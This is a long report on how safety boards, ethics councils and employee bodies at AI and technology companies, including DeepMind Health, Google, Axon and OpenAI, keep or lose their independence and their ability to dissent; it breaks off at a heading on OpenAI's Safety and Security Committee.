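# Independence and dissent in AI safety boards and employee representation at frontier AI companies

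## What safety boards and employee bodies are, and how they can lose their critics

AI safety boards are committees, councils and trusts that AI companies set up to advise on the risks of their systems, or to oversee how managers handle those risks. Employee bodies, of which trade unions are the best known, give a company's staff a collective voice about their work. This report covers those at the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs decide largely for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release, so it matters a good deal whether they listen to insiders who think it is unsafe.

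Ordinary company law gives that person little help. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the American default, in which stockholders elect the directors and may remove them, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive's team hires and manages everyone else. Each person in the chain answers to someone above, up to the stockholders, whose stake is financial. A safety board or a union adds a second line of accountability. Some of these groups are advisory bodies, meaning the company may decline their recommendations. Others are oversight bodies, which have at least one binding power, such as delaying a release or electing directors.

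Few companies document much oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve AI companies had published to explain how they will manage severe risks. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal audit, the department that checks whether a company's own controls work. These scores reflect what companies wrote down, and company arrangements change. By October 2026, Anthropic also had a safety and risk committee on its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which describes the company's stock-market filing.

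### Five kinds of body

The loosest arrangement is the external advisory council, a group of academics, clinicians or other outsiders whom a company invites to comment on its plans. Members hold no office in the company, and their influence depends on persuasion and the embarrassment a public resignation would cause. The company keeps the power to decide, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced such a group in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025): "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". A company can give outsiders more power by contract, but this is rare. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram.

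A board-level committee consists of the company's own directors. They sit above management and can overrule it if the full board has given them that authority, which readers can't infer from the committee's title. When OpenAI (2024) formed its Safety and Security Committee, the members could only make recommendations, and they included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Later that year, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced a committee without Altman that could, along with the full board, delay a release.

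The internal staff committee is further down, and its members are employees who review other employees' work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, recommends safeguards, and company leaders can approve or reject its advice under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Staff reviewers usually know far more about a model than any outsider does, but they work for the people whose plans they review, and managers can reorganise or dissolve their group. It can be hard for outsiders to establish whether this has happened. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

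A trust with power to elect directors sits outside the company's chain of command. Its trustees hold a special class of shares for a stated purpose, and those shares let them choose some or most of the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the leading example. Its trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the company's prospectus that lets them dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who object to a release have to act through the directors they chose, or replace them.

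Unions and other elected employee bodies differ from all of these because their authority comes from the workforce. Union recognition means an employer accepts, voluntarily or by legal order, that a union bargains for a defined group of staff. In Britain, where [employees of Google DeepMind](#) are seeking recognition, bargaining can cover terms of employment, hiring and dismissal, work allocation and discipline, according to *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

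That list includes dismissal and discipline, which largely determine what an employee risks by objecting, but not model releases. The allocation of work also matters. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that organisers at DeepMind want staff to be able to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. Most British collective agreements are binding "in honour only", so neither side can enforce them in court, and a union's last resort against an employer who breaks one is industrial action. A company may also talk to staff groups that have no bargaining rights. In ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, Google refers to "internal employee representative groups" in Britain. The access agreement lets Prospect address Google's staff but not yet bargain for them.

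### Five questions about independence

Knowing which kind of body one is looking at settles less than it might seem to. A council of outsiders can be timid and a committee of employees stubborn. Independence, in the sense used here, is the ability to reach and state a judgment without depending on those judged for appointment, pay, information or continued membership. Five questions test for it:

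- Who appoints the members?
- Who pays them?
- What information do they see?
- What may they publish?
- Who can remove them?

Schuett and colleagues argue that a board is more independent if it picks its own later members, since a company that keeps filling the seats can change the board's direction over time. But the company nearly always chooses the first members, and if a board then picks its own members, nobody outside it can correct a bad run of choices. The paper leaves open who should oversee a powerful ethics board.

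A company that funds a board directly can use the money as leverage, but unpaid members will rarely have the time to study a complicated model. Meta dealt with this by funding a trust several years in advance and letting the trust finance the board. According to Anthropic (2026), its trustees hold no equity in the company, which removes one financial reason to favour a profitable release.

Information is probably the hardest of the five to judge from outside. Managers can withhold a test result, deliver it the night before a vote or bury it in a long document, and even a board with full formal powers may still approve the release. Members can protect themselves by talking to staff directly and comparing accounts. Schuett and colleagues caution that management reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' reports too pessimistic.

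The question about publication covers whether members are free to state their views publicly. A member who may speak only in meetings depends on the company to tell everyone else what happened there. Removal includes more than dismissal. If a term lasts a year and the chief executive decides on renewals, the chief executive can remove a critic by letting the term expire.

### A menu of design choices

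A company that creates a board settles these questions, even if it never considers them. Schuett and colleagues, from Stanford University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describe in more detail how a board could be designed to reduce risks from advanced AI. They group the options into five choices.

The first is the board's responsibilities. It could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. A board can combine these roles, but adding a reviewer may not improve safety, because other teams may check less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

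A safety board's legal structure involves a trade-off between independence and access to information. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that binds the company, and its members are less exposed to the company's internal incentives. But it is slower to learn what is happening inside, and few companies will want to give up that much control. An internal board gets information more easily, but senior managers can disband it, and its members have less protection when they argue for unpopular measures. Even with a binding contract, a board cannot physically stop a release. If the company ignores its decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract.

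Membership decisions include how people join and leave, how many members there are, what they know, how much time they give and whether they are paid. Most of the boards in the paper had between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can take on more cases and include a wider range of views, but smaller ones reach agreement more easily. According to the paper, the first appointments are especially important, because a poor choice can cause a board to fail before it has done any work.

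A board's decision-making rules affect whether it can act. A high voting threshold or quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) biases a board towards doing nothing. A board that can meet only when the company calls a meeting cannot respond to an emergency. The remaining choice is the board's resources, which include money, information and access to outside experts.

The paper presents a reasoned list of options and says that no one design suits every company. It does not test which boards worked. It treats a board as an extra layer of defence whose value depends mostly on its members. It asks which decisions a board should document and who should see the records, but it does not discuss minority reports, which is a significant omission for anyone interested in dissent. A minority report is a written statement by members who disagree with a decision, kept or published with that decision.

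### Where dissent disappears

Dissent here means stated disagreement with a decision or plan by someone entitled to be consulted on it or employed to work on it. It can be lost at three points, the first of which is the choice of members. A company that never invites its sharpest critics won't have to explain their dissenting votes or dismiss them. This loss is very hard to prove, because there may also be innocent reasons for leaving a particular person out.

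Whether a disagreement is preserved depends on how minutes and reports are written. Suppose a committee of five votes four to one to release a model. The minutes could record only that the committee approved the release, or they could record the split and include the fifth member's reasons. Both versions are accurate, but only the second allows a new director, or an investigator after an accident, to learn that someone had foreseen the problem. It also matters who can read the minutes. Meta's Oversight Board circulates them to its members within a week but does not release them publicly.

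The rules for removing members affect how much they risk by speaking out. Under removal for cause, a company can remove a member only on listed grounds, such as misconduct, and not for their views. Schuett and colleagues recommend this sort of protection. An outside adviser who is removed may lose a fee and some prestige, while an employee can lose a salary and perhaps a career in a small field.

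These losses can produce two different conditions, capture and silencing. A body is captured when it has come to serve those it was meant to check. For example, a safety council's members might serve renewable two-year terms. The chief executive renews the terms of members he finds constructive and lets the others' terms lapse. Six years later, the council approves every release unanimously. Its members all sincerely believe they are doing their job, and nobody has forbidden them to say anything.

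Silencing means preventing people from expressing dissent, or punishing them for it, through contracts, dismissal, exclusion or withheld information. For example, an engineer might write a memo warning that a model's safeguards failed a test. Her manager takes her off the review committee before it meets and tells her not to circulate the memo. She still thinks the model is dangerous, but the people voting on it don't know that.

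Private conversations would uncover the problem in the engineer's case but not in the council's, because its members have no suppressed objection to reveal. The two conditions can also reinforce each other through what lawyers and journalists often call a chilling effect, in which people keep quiet because of what happened, or might happen, to others who spoke. If the engineer's colleagues see what became of her memo and stop writing their own, the company does not need to silence anyone again. Sometimes their silence will reflect agreement, but outsiders cannot tell when it does.

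### Confidentiality and proof

Companies have good reasons not to open all of this to the public. A safety review may contain trade secrets or details of a weakness that an attacker could use. Members may speak less frankly if they expect their remarks to become public. A company also has to be able to reach a final decision. If every objection reopened the question, one determined member could block any release, even if the objection was wrong.

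Outsiders cannot take a company's word that it listened. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). That standard is hard for a committee to satisfy when it meets in private.

In October 2026, OpenAI was reported to have dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information", while a member of Congress saw the dismissals as the firing of whistleblowers. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports both accounts. A month later, OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety researchers given access inside a company to examine its models and practices. Some researchers complained that the evaluators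 could not read internal messages and needed approval to speak with many employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

One of those evaluators, Apollo Research, negotiated a partial compromise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. A board could similarly disclose that a vote was split but withhold the technical details. On a committee of four, though, that alone might let colleagues and reporters identify the dissenter.

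## Three early external boards: DeepMind Health's reviewers, Google's 2019 council and Axon's ethics board

Companies rarely publish the terms on which they appoint outside critics, or the advice those critics give. Three advisory boards that companies announced between 2016 and 2019 are unusually well documented, with records that together include budgets, contracts, a vote count and a resignation statement. The boards ended for quite different reasons, and Axon's was the only one whose members brought about its end.

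### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, in July 2015. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage with few early symptoms. That autumn the Royal Free transferred five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test the app.

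DeepMind announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers when it opened its health division, DeepMind Health, in February 2016. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel. He writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the company knew a link between Google and patient records would attract criticism. *New Scientist* published a critical feature that April, and DeepMind and its partner hospital replaced their data agreement in November.

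Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose the reviewers himself. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) called this an "ad hoc method of selection", though none of the nine reviewers had worked with him before and many had never met him. Suleyman wrote in the same report that he wanted people "who could be angry and critical". He probably meant it, because he gave them money and legal freedom that a company that wanted a panel only for appearances would have little reason to offer. But the arrangement depended on the good intentions of one executive, who could change his mind or leave.

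The reviewers took no pay at first, to show their independence, and some lost money by serving. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year and had to ask DeepMind, the company they were reviewing, for a larger budget, which it agreed to provide.

The reviewers soon decided that unpaid work was unsustainable, because members whose employers did not donate their time struggled to do enough. They considered asking a foundation to pay them but preferred a fee from DeepMind. They thought this should come with fixed terms and a more independent way of choosing members. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), each reviewer would receive £6,157 a year. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, and DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make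 the final decision. The reviewers had suggested staggered three-year terms, but the new appointments ran for one year, with a suggested maximum of three years in total. The reviewers agreed to all of these arrangements.

Their freedom to speak was much better protected. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, and they could talk to the press at any time. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing". Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement in comments to the Science Media Centre and urged other companies to follow it. The reviewers accepted one limit in 2018, agreeing to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind could use that time to prepare a reply, but it could not block publication.

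The reviewers used this freedom to commission checks that companies usually keep private. First Base Technologies, a security firm, examined the app, the servers and the data centre over two weeks. It found 11 vulnerabilities, ten low in severity and one medium, and the reviewers published its reports. When Huppert asked Microsoft's health division whether it would consider a similar audit, the division told him there was no need because it knew its software was secure.

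The reviewers also asked a law firm, Mills & Reeve, whether DeepMind had broken the law over the Royal Free data. The firm concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, handling the records on the hospital's behalf, and it found no evidence of a breach of confidence. The day before the report came out, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The reviewers later noted that her conclusion agreed with their legal advice about DeepMind's role. But that advice also meant the reviewers could not answer the most serious question, whether the transfer should have happened at all, because they had no role in reviewing the hospital and declined to comment on its duties. Patients had to rely on the regulator for an answer.

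Most of the criticisms in the first report were practical. The reviewers thought the original data agreement had been unclear and that DeepMind did not understand well enough how hard it is to introduce new technology in hospitals. They also thought it had done too little to address public fears that it would share data with Google. A year later they revisited these concerns and printed DeepMind's answers beside their own assessments. They found a "radical transformation" in public engagement, but DeepMind still had not properly explained its relationship with Google.

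In the second report, the reviewers also asked how far anyone could rely on DeepMind Health's promises. They asked whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, could order it to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could undo commitments that went further than the law required. They also worried that hospitals might become locked into DeepMind's systems.

DeepMind's website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", which was already causing confusion because a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers accepted that Google's cloud was secure but wanted DeepMind to explain what the promise meant. They drew up 12 principles for judging the company every year, including that staff should be able to raise concerns without fear of personal consequences. They also recommended that DeepMind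 find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

Five months later, in November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the review panel. A DeepMind spokesperson quoted by MacSurfer said the panel had been a structure for "a UK entity" and was unlikely to be right for a global effort.

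The panel was a voluntary commitment of the kind it had warned about, and it lapsed when the organisation around it changed, without anyone having to dismiss a reviewer or even disagree with one. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans for a similar panel or for publishing its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done. DeepMind employees later asked for an ethics board as part of their union campaign.

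None of this proves that Google closed the panel to escape its criticism. Earlier that year, DeepMind had agreed new terms with the reviewers and appointed three new ones. Google also discussed restructuring the panel before closing it, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. In the Journal's account, members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Those doubts are hard to reconcile with the annual reports, in which the reviewers described "almost unfettered access" and said the company had been "very open with us".

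Huppert's partial explanation is that the reviewers had a right to information from DeepMind Health but could not learn about matters at Alphabet that required a confidentiality agreement. They had not signed one, which left them free to speak but without information about the part of the business that worried them most. Huppert calls the results a "mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved the way DeepMind Health worked but did not manage to show that the company was trustworthy. He suggests that journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they sometimes took frank criticism as a hint of something worse.

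The public learned what the reviewers spent, whom they hired, what they recommended and how DeepMind replied. Few company boards disclose nearly as much. But the reviewers wrote as "we" and recorded no disagreements among themselves, so outsiders cannot tell how many shared the doubts the Journal reported.

### Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council

Google announced another outside body on 26 March 2019, while the DeepMind panel was winding down. Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) presented it as a complement to the internal processes behind Google's AI Principles, the ethical rules the company had adopted the year before. The council's eight members were to meet four times during 2019. Google planned to publish a report at the end of the year, according to CDRinfo's *Google Establishes External Advisory Council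 For Responsible Development of AI* (2019).

Know Your Meme's *Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* lists the council's eight members. They were Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University; the philosopher Luciano Floridi; the computer scientists Joanna Bryson and De Kai; the mathematician Bubacarr Bah; William Burns, a former American diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

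James's appointment drew objections almost immediately. Business Insider reported that a university researcher had criticised her for anti-trans and anti-immigrant views. On 30 March Acquisti wrote on Twitter that he had declined his invitation to the council because he did not believe it was the right forum for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. He did not mention James. Two days later a group of Google employees published a petition asking the company to remove her, and more than 2,000 of their colleagues signed it.

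The petitioners argued that the harms of AI fall most heavily on people who already face discrimination, including trans people and immigrants. Google had said the council would discuss facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. On this view, James's opinions were relevant to the job because she would be advising on whether Google's systems treated people fairly while publicly opposing legal protections for some of them. The petitioners also did not want Google to lend prestige to her positions by giving her a seat on an ethics council.

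The case for including James is that Google (2019) promised "a diverse set of perspectives" when it introduced the council's members. People of every political persuasion use Google's products, and many Americans share her conservatism. A council made up only of people Google's staff found agreeable would struggle to notice what the staff had missed. James would have been one of eight members of a body that could only advise, so the others could have argued with her openly. She later complained in the *Washington Post* that she had wanted to help and had met with hostility.

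The petitioners were publicly dissenting from a decision by their own senior management, but they asked Google to remove a member because of her opinions. A rule of removal only for cause exists to prevent this, and it must also protect members whom staff dislike. Demands over membership can exclude dissent even when dissenters make them. Google could more easily have respected both sides by consulting staff before naming anyone, because staff could then have objected to a candidate without asking the company to expel a member.

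On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to Walker's post saying that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board". This ended the appointments of James and all the other remaining members, including Bryson and Floridi, whom nobody had petitioned against.

The five questions about independence can be answered briefly for Google's council. Google picked the members and could end their appointments whenever it liked. The council closed before it could do any work, so any promises about pay or access to information were never tested, and the planned report never appeared. Only a list of names, a statement of purpose and a closing note remain. The note doesn't mention James, Acquisti or the petition, so readers can't tell whether Google had concluded that James was a bad choice or only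 that defending her wasn't worth the trouble.

### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon makes Tasers, body cameras and software for police forces. It is not a frontier lab, but its case is worth studying because the members of its ethics board published both a vote and their reasons for leaving. Axon launched the board in April 2018 to give expert guidance on its AI products, particularly their effect on communities (Axon, 2018). The members included academics, digital rights advocates and police officers, and met twice a year, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. One member, Jeremy Gillula, told MuckRock that the board was advisory and would not directly affect policy.

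Axon promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed the board. In 2019 the members recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon pledged to follow their advice. Later that year, after Axon said it planned to sell automated licence plate readers, the members called for regulation of the readers across the industry.

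In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members credited themselves with other successes. They said Axon had, for example, withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The members had just lost faith in the company, so they had little reason to flatter it.

In the spring of 2022, Axon brought the board a proposal for a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use the drones only where they might spare an officer from firing a gun, so the drones could conceivably save lives. The board voted 8–4 to advise against the trial. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need. They began writing a public report on the proposal and their deliberations, but Axon acted before they finished it.

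On 24 May a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, where they would wait until an AI-powered surveillance system activated them. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that "the only viable response to a mass shooter is another person with a gun" and that there had to be something better. If the Taser failed, the drone could ram the attacker, according to Fortune (2022).

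The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith not to go public before consulting the members, as the board's operating principles required. The members wrote in their statement that none of them had expected the announcement, but also that they had pleaded with Axon beforehand to pull back. Presumably they learned of the plan in time to object but too late to deliberate.

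Nine members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that the plan would harm communities that police already watch too closely, and that it had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. For years they had warned Axon against real-time, persistent surveillance. They accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it had done before, but they would not accept the company rushing ahead without asking for it. The Policing Project gave up its role at the same time.

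Accounts differ on how many members the board had. Fortune gives twelve, Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen, and Schuett and colleagues put the resignations at nine out of eleven. Twelve people voted in the 8–4 decision, so twelve is the best figure, although the resignation statement gives no total and a thirteenth member could have missed the vote.

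Eight of the twelve board members had opposed the trial, but nine resigned. If the same twelve people were still on the board in June, at least one of those who left had been willing to test an armed drone. This suggests that the resignations were not simply a protest by the winning side of the vote, and it fits the members' own emphasis on Axon's broken commitment to consult them.

Smith defended the idea, telling the Associated Press that it could save lives and belonged in the public conversation about school safety (*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, carried by MPR News, 2022). Axon made a similar argument when it paused the project that week, insisting that the announcement was meant to start a conversation. The argument has some merit, since the public has a better claim to debate armed drones in schools than a private board does. But Smith could have consulted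 the board before going to the public, and a delay of a week or two would have done him little harm. It is unclear how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because the plan was attracting wider criticism at the same time.

Axon appointed the board's members, including three added to increase the representation of women and minorities, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. The resignation statement does not mention pay. The board was well informed for a long time. Members could see what the company was thinking of building as well as what it sold, and they considered this access unparalleled. This access failed when Smith changed the plan and did not bring the new version to them. Members could publish their reports and speak freely. The protection of their seats never became an issue because the nine critics resigned.

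The public learned that the vote on Axon's board was divided, which is more than it learned from DeepMind's reviewers or Google's council. The statement explains why a trial might save a life, but it does not include the four supporters' own reasons or identify how any member voted. If the board had finished its report before the announcement, readers might have had both sides in full. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*, the project continued to work with former members to publish their findings.

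By September Axon had a new body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, whose members were mostly community leaders and academics. Regina Holloway, an Axon vice-president, said in a company release carried by TMCnet (2022) that they would help bring justice and equity into product development. The new council has some advantages over the old board, as its members may know more about how policing affects the people subject to it. It has also published a year-end report for 2023.

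But the council evaluates only a limited number of early-stage products each year, not the complete product line, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. A company that controls which products its advisers review can avoid an unwelcome vote by not asking for one. The Markup reported that Axon bought a maker of military drones in 2023. The purchase does not show that Axon had revived the plan for schools, but drones remained part of its business after most of the people who had voted on them had left.

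## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's directors had far more power in November 2023 than Axon's advisers, who could do little more than resign when the company bypassed them. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. Four of them did so, and three of those four had left the board within two weeks. OpenAI has since created a board committee with authority to delay releases, and two state attorneys general made that authority a condition of letting the company restructure. Much of what outsiders know about how these bodies worked comes from a lawsuit.

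### A contest over removal

OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three did not work at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. No shareholders could vote the directors out. A majority of the directors could remove the chief executive or another director.

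In October Toner's centre published a paper she had co-written on how governments and companies make their intentions credible. It compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's decision to hold back a chatbot. Altman objected. The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI, and he told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

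Altman had a reasonable point, since directors usually argue with a company's managers in private, and a regulator might well quote a director who criticized the company in public. But Toner was a director of a charity whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, and she worked as an AI policy researcher. A board that expels a member over a few pages of criticism will find it harder to recruit another who writes honestly about the industry.

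Altman discussed Toner's removal with other directors. She later alleged that he had lied to them to push her out. A person familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had been clumsy in trying to remove her but had not tried to manipulate the board.

Sutskever was meanwhile preparing a case against Altman. In a deposition in October 2025, he testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He wanted them to dismiss Altman, and he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He testified that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. Although he was a co-founder and a director with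 a vote, he had kept a serious objection largely to himself until then.

Toner's seat mattered because dismissing Altman took four of six votes, and exactly four directors were willing to do it. If she had left without being replaced, the other three could still have formed a majority of the remaining five. If someone loyal to Altman had replaced her, the vote would have been tied at three each.

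On 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their statement said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered both men jobs and soon extended the offer to anyone who wanted to follow them.

On 20 November OpenAI's employees began signing a letter that threatened to accept jobs at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, and the later board put the final share at over 95%. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

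The letter is strong evidence that the directors had misjudged their staff. It is weaker evidence about whether Altman had misled the board, because few signatories can have known what he had told it. Many also had money at stake, as OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Once most of a team had signed, anyone who refused risked standing out. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

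The two sides reached a deal on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

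The directors always had the legal power to remove Altman, but they had no way to keep the company together afterwards and had not given employees enough information to take their side.

### Testimony at the Musk trial

Toner and McCauley gave their accounts under oath after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he co-founded and now competes with. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and jurors watched recordings of both women's depositions.

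Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley sorted the board's worries about Altman into "buckets", including resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the commercial business when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

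Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. She said she was used to the board not being informed about things. Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence should be treated with some caution, though it agrees with Toner's on this point.

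In 2024, OpenAI's later directors answered the complaint about ChatGPT by saying that the company had released it as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair reason for not expecting the launch to be momentous, but it doesn't really explain why nobody sent a message to the directors serving at the time.

Mira Murati, the former technology chief, had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo and became interim chief executive when Altman was dismissed. The Khaleej Times reported her testimony that Altman had spread chaos and distrust among top executives. She also said she had worried about the company "completely blowing up". Sutskever conceded in his deposition that the board had rushed the dismissal, which he attributed to its inexperience. He had also relied on Murati for incidents he had not witnessed.

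The lawyers disputed whether Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts they had asked him to assume.

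*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) covers Altman's first day of testimony. When Musk's lawyer asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he rejected Musk's charge that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that only a for-profit structure could raise the money the company needed.

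The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that the jurors had to decide whether the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. The verdict did not settle whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman in November 2023, because the jurors were not asked that question.

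### The WilmerHale review

The investigation promised in the November 2023 deal was supposed to answer that question. Taylor and Summers supervised it for the new board and hired WilmerHale, an American law firm, to examine the events that led to the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, executives and advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

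OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024. According to its summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also faulted the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning the people most affected. Altman rejoined the board, three new directors were appointed, and OpenAI promised stronger conflict-of-interest rules and an anonymous hotline for staff.

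Toner and McCauley repeated their criticisms in *The Economist* that May and argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. They wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The old directors said they dismissed Altman because they could not rely on what he told them, and never announced that a dangerous product was the reason. A board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot check a safety claim either, so to that extent the dispute about honesty was also about safety. Altman may also have misled the old directors but been candid with the new ones, who had much more power over him after the investigation began.

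OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review but has never published a report by the firm, so the evidence that could settle the matter is not public. The announcement does not establish that WilmerHale wrote a report, since lawyers can deliver their findings orally. Readers have to rely on directors who had just decided to keep Altman, and cannot see which incidents WilmerHale examined, whether it thought he had lied about any of them, or how it weighed conflicting witnesses.

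OpenAI had good reasons for discretion. Witnesses may have spoken freely because they expected confidentiality, and Musk had first sued OpenAI eight days before the announcement, which would make lawyers cautious about releasing documents. OpenAI could still have published a redacted report or a list of the allegations with a finding on each, and let the former directors attach a reply.

The old board did not put much more on the public record. It gave one short reason for the dismissal and published no evidence, even when nearly all staff were demanding an explanation. Sutskever's memo became public only because Musk's lawyers obtained it, about two years after he wrote it.

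### How the Safety and Security Committee changed

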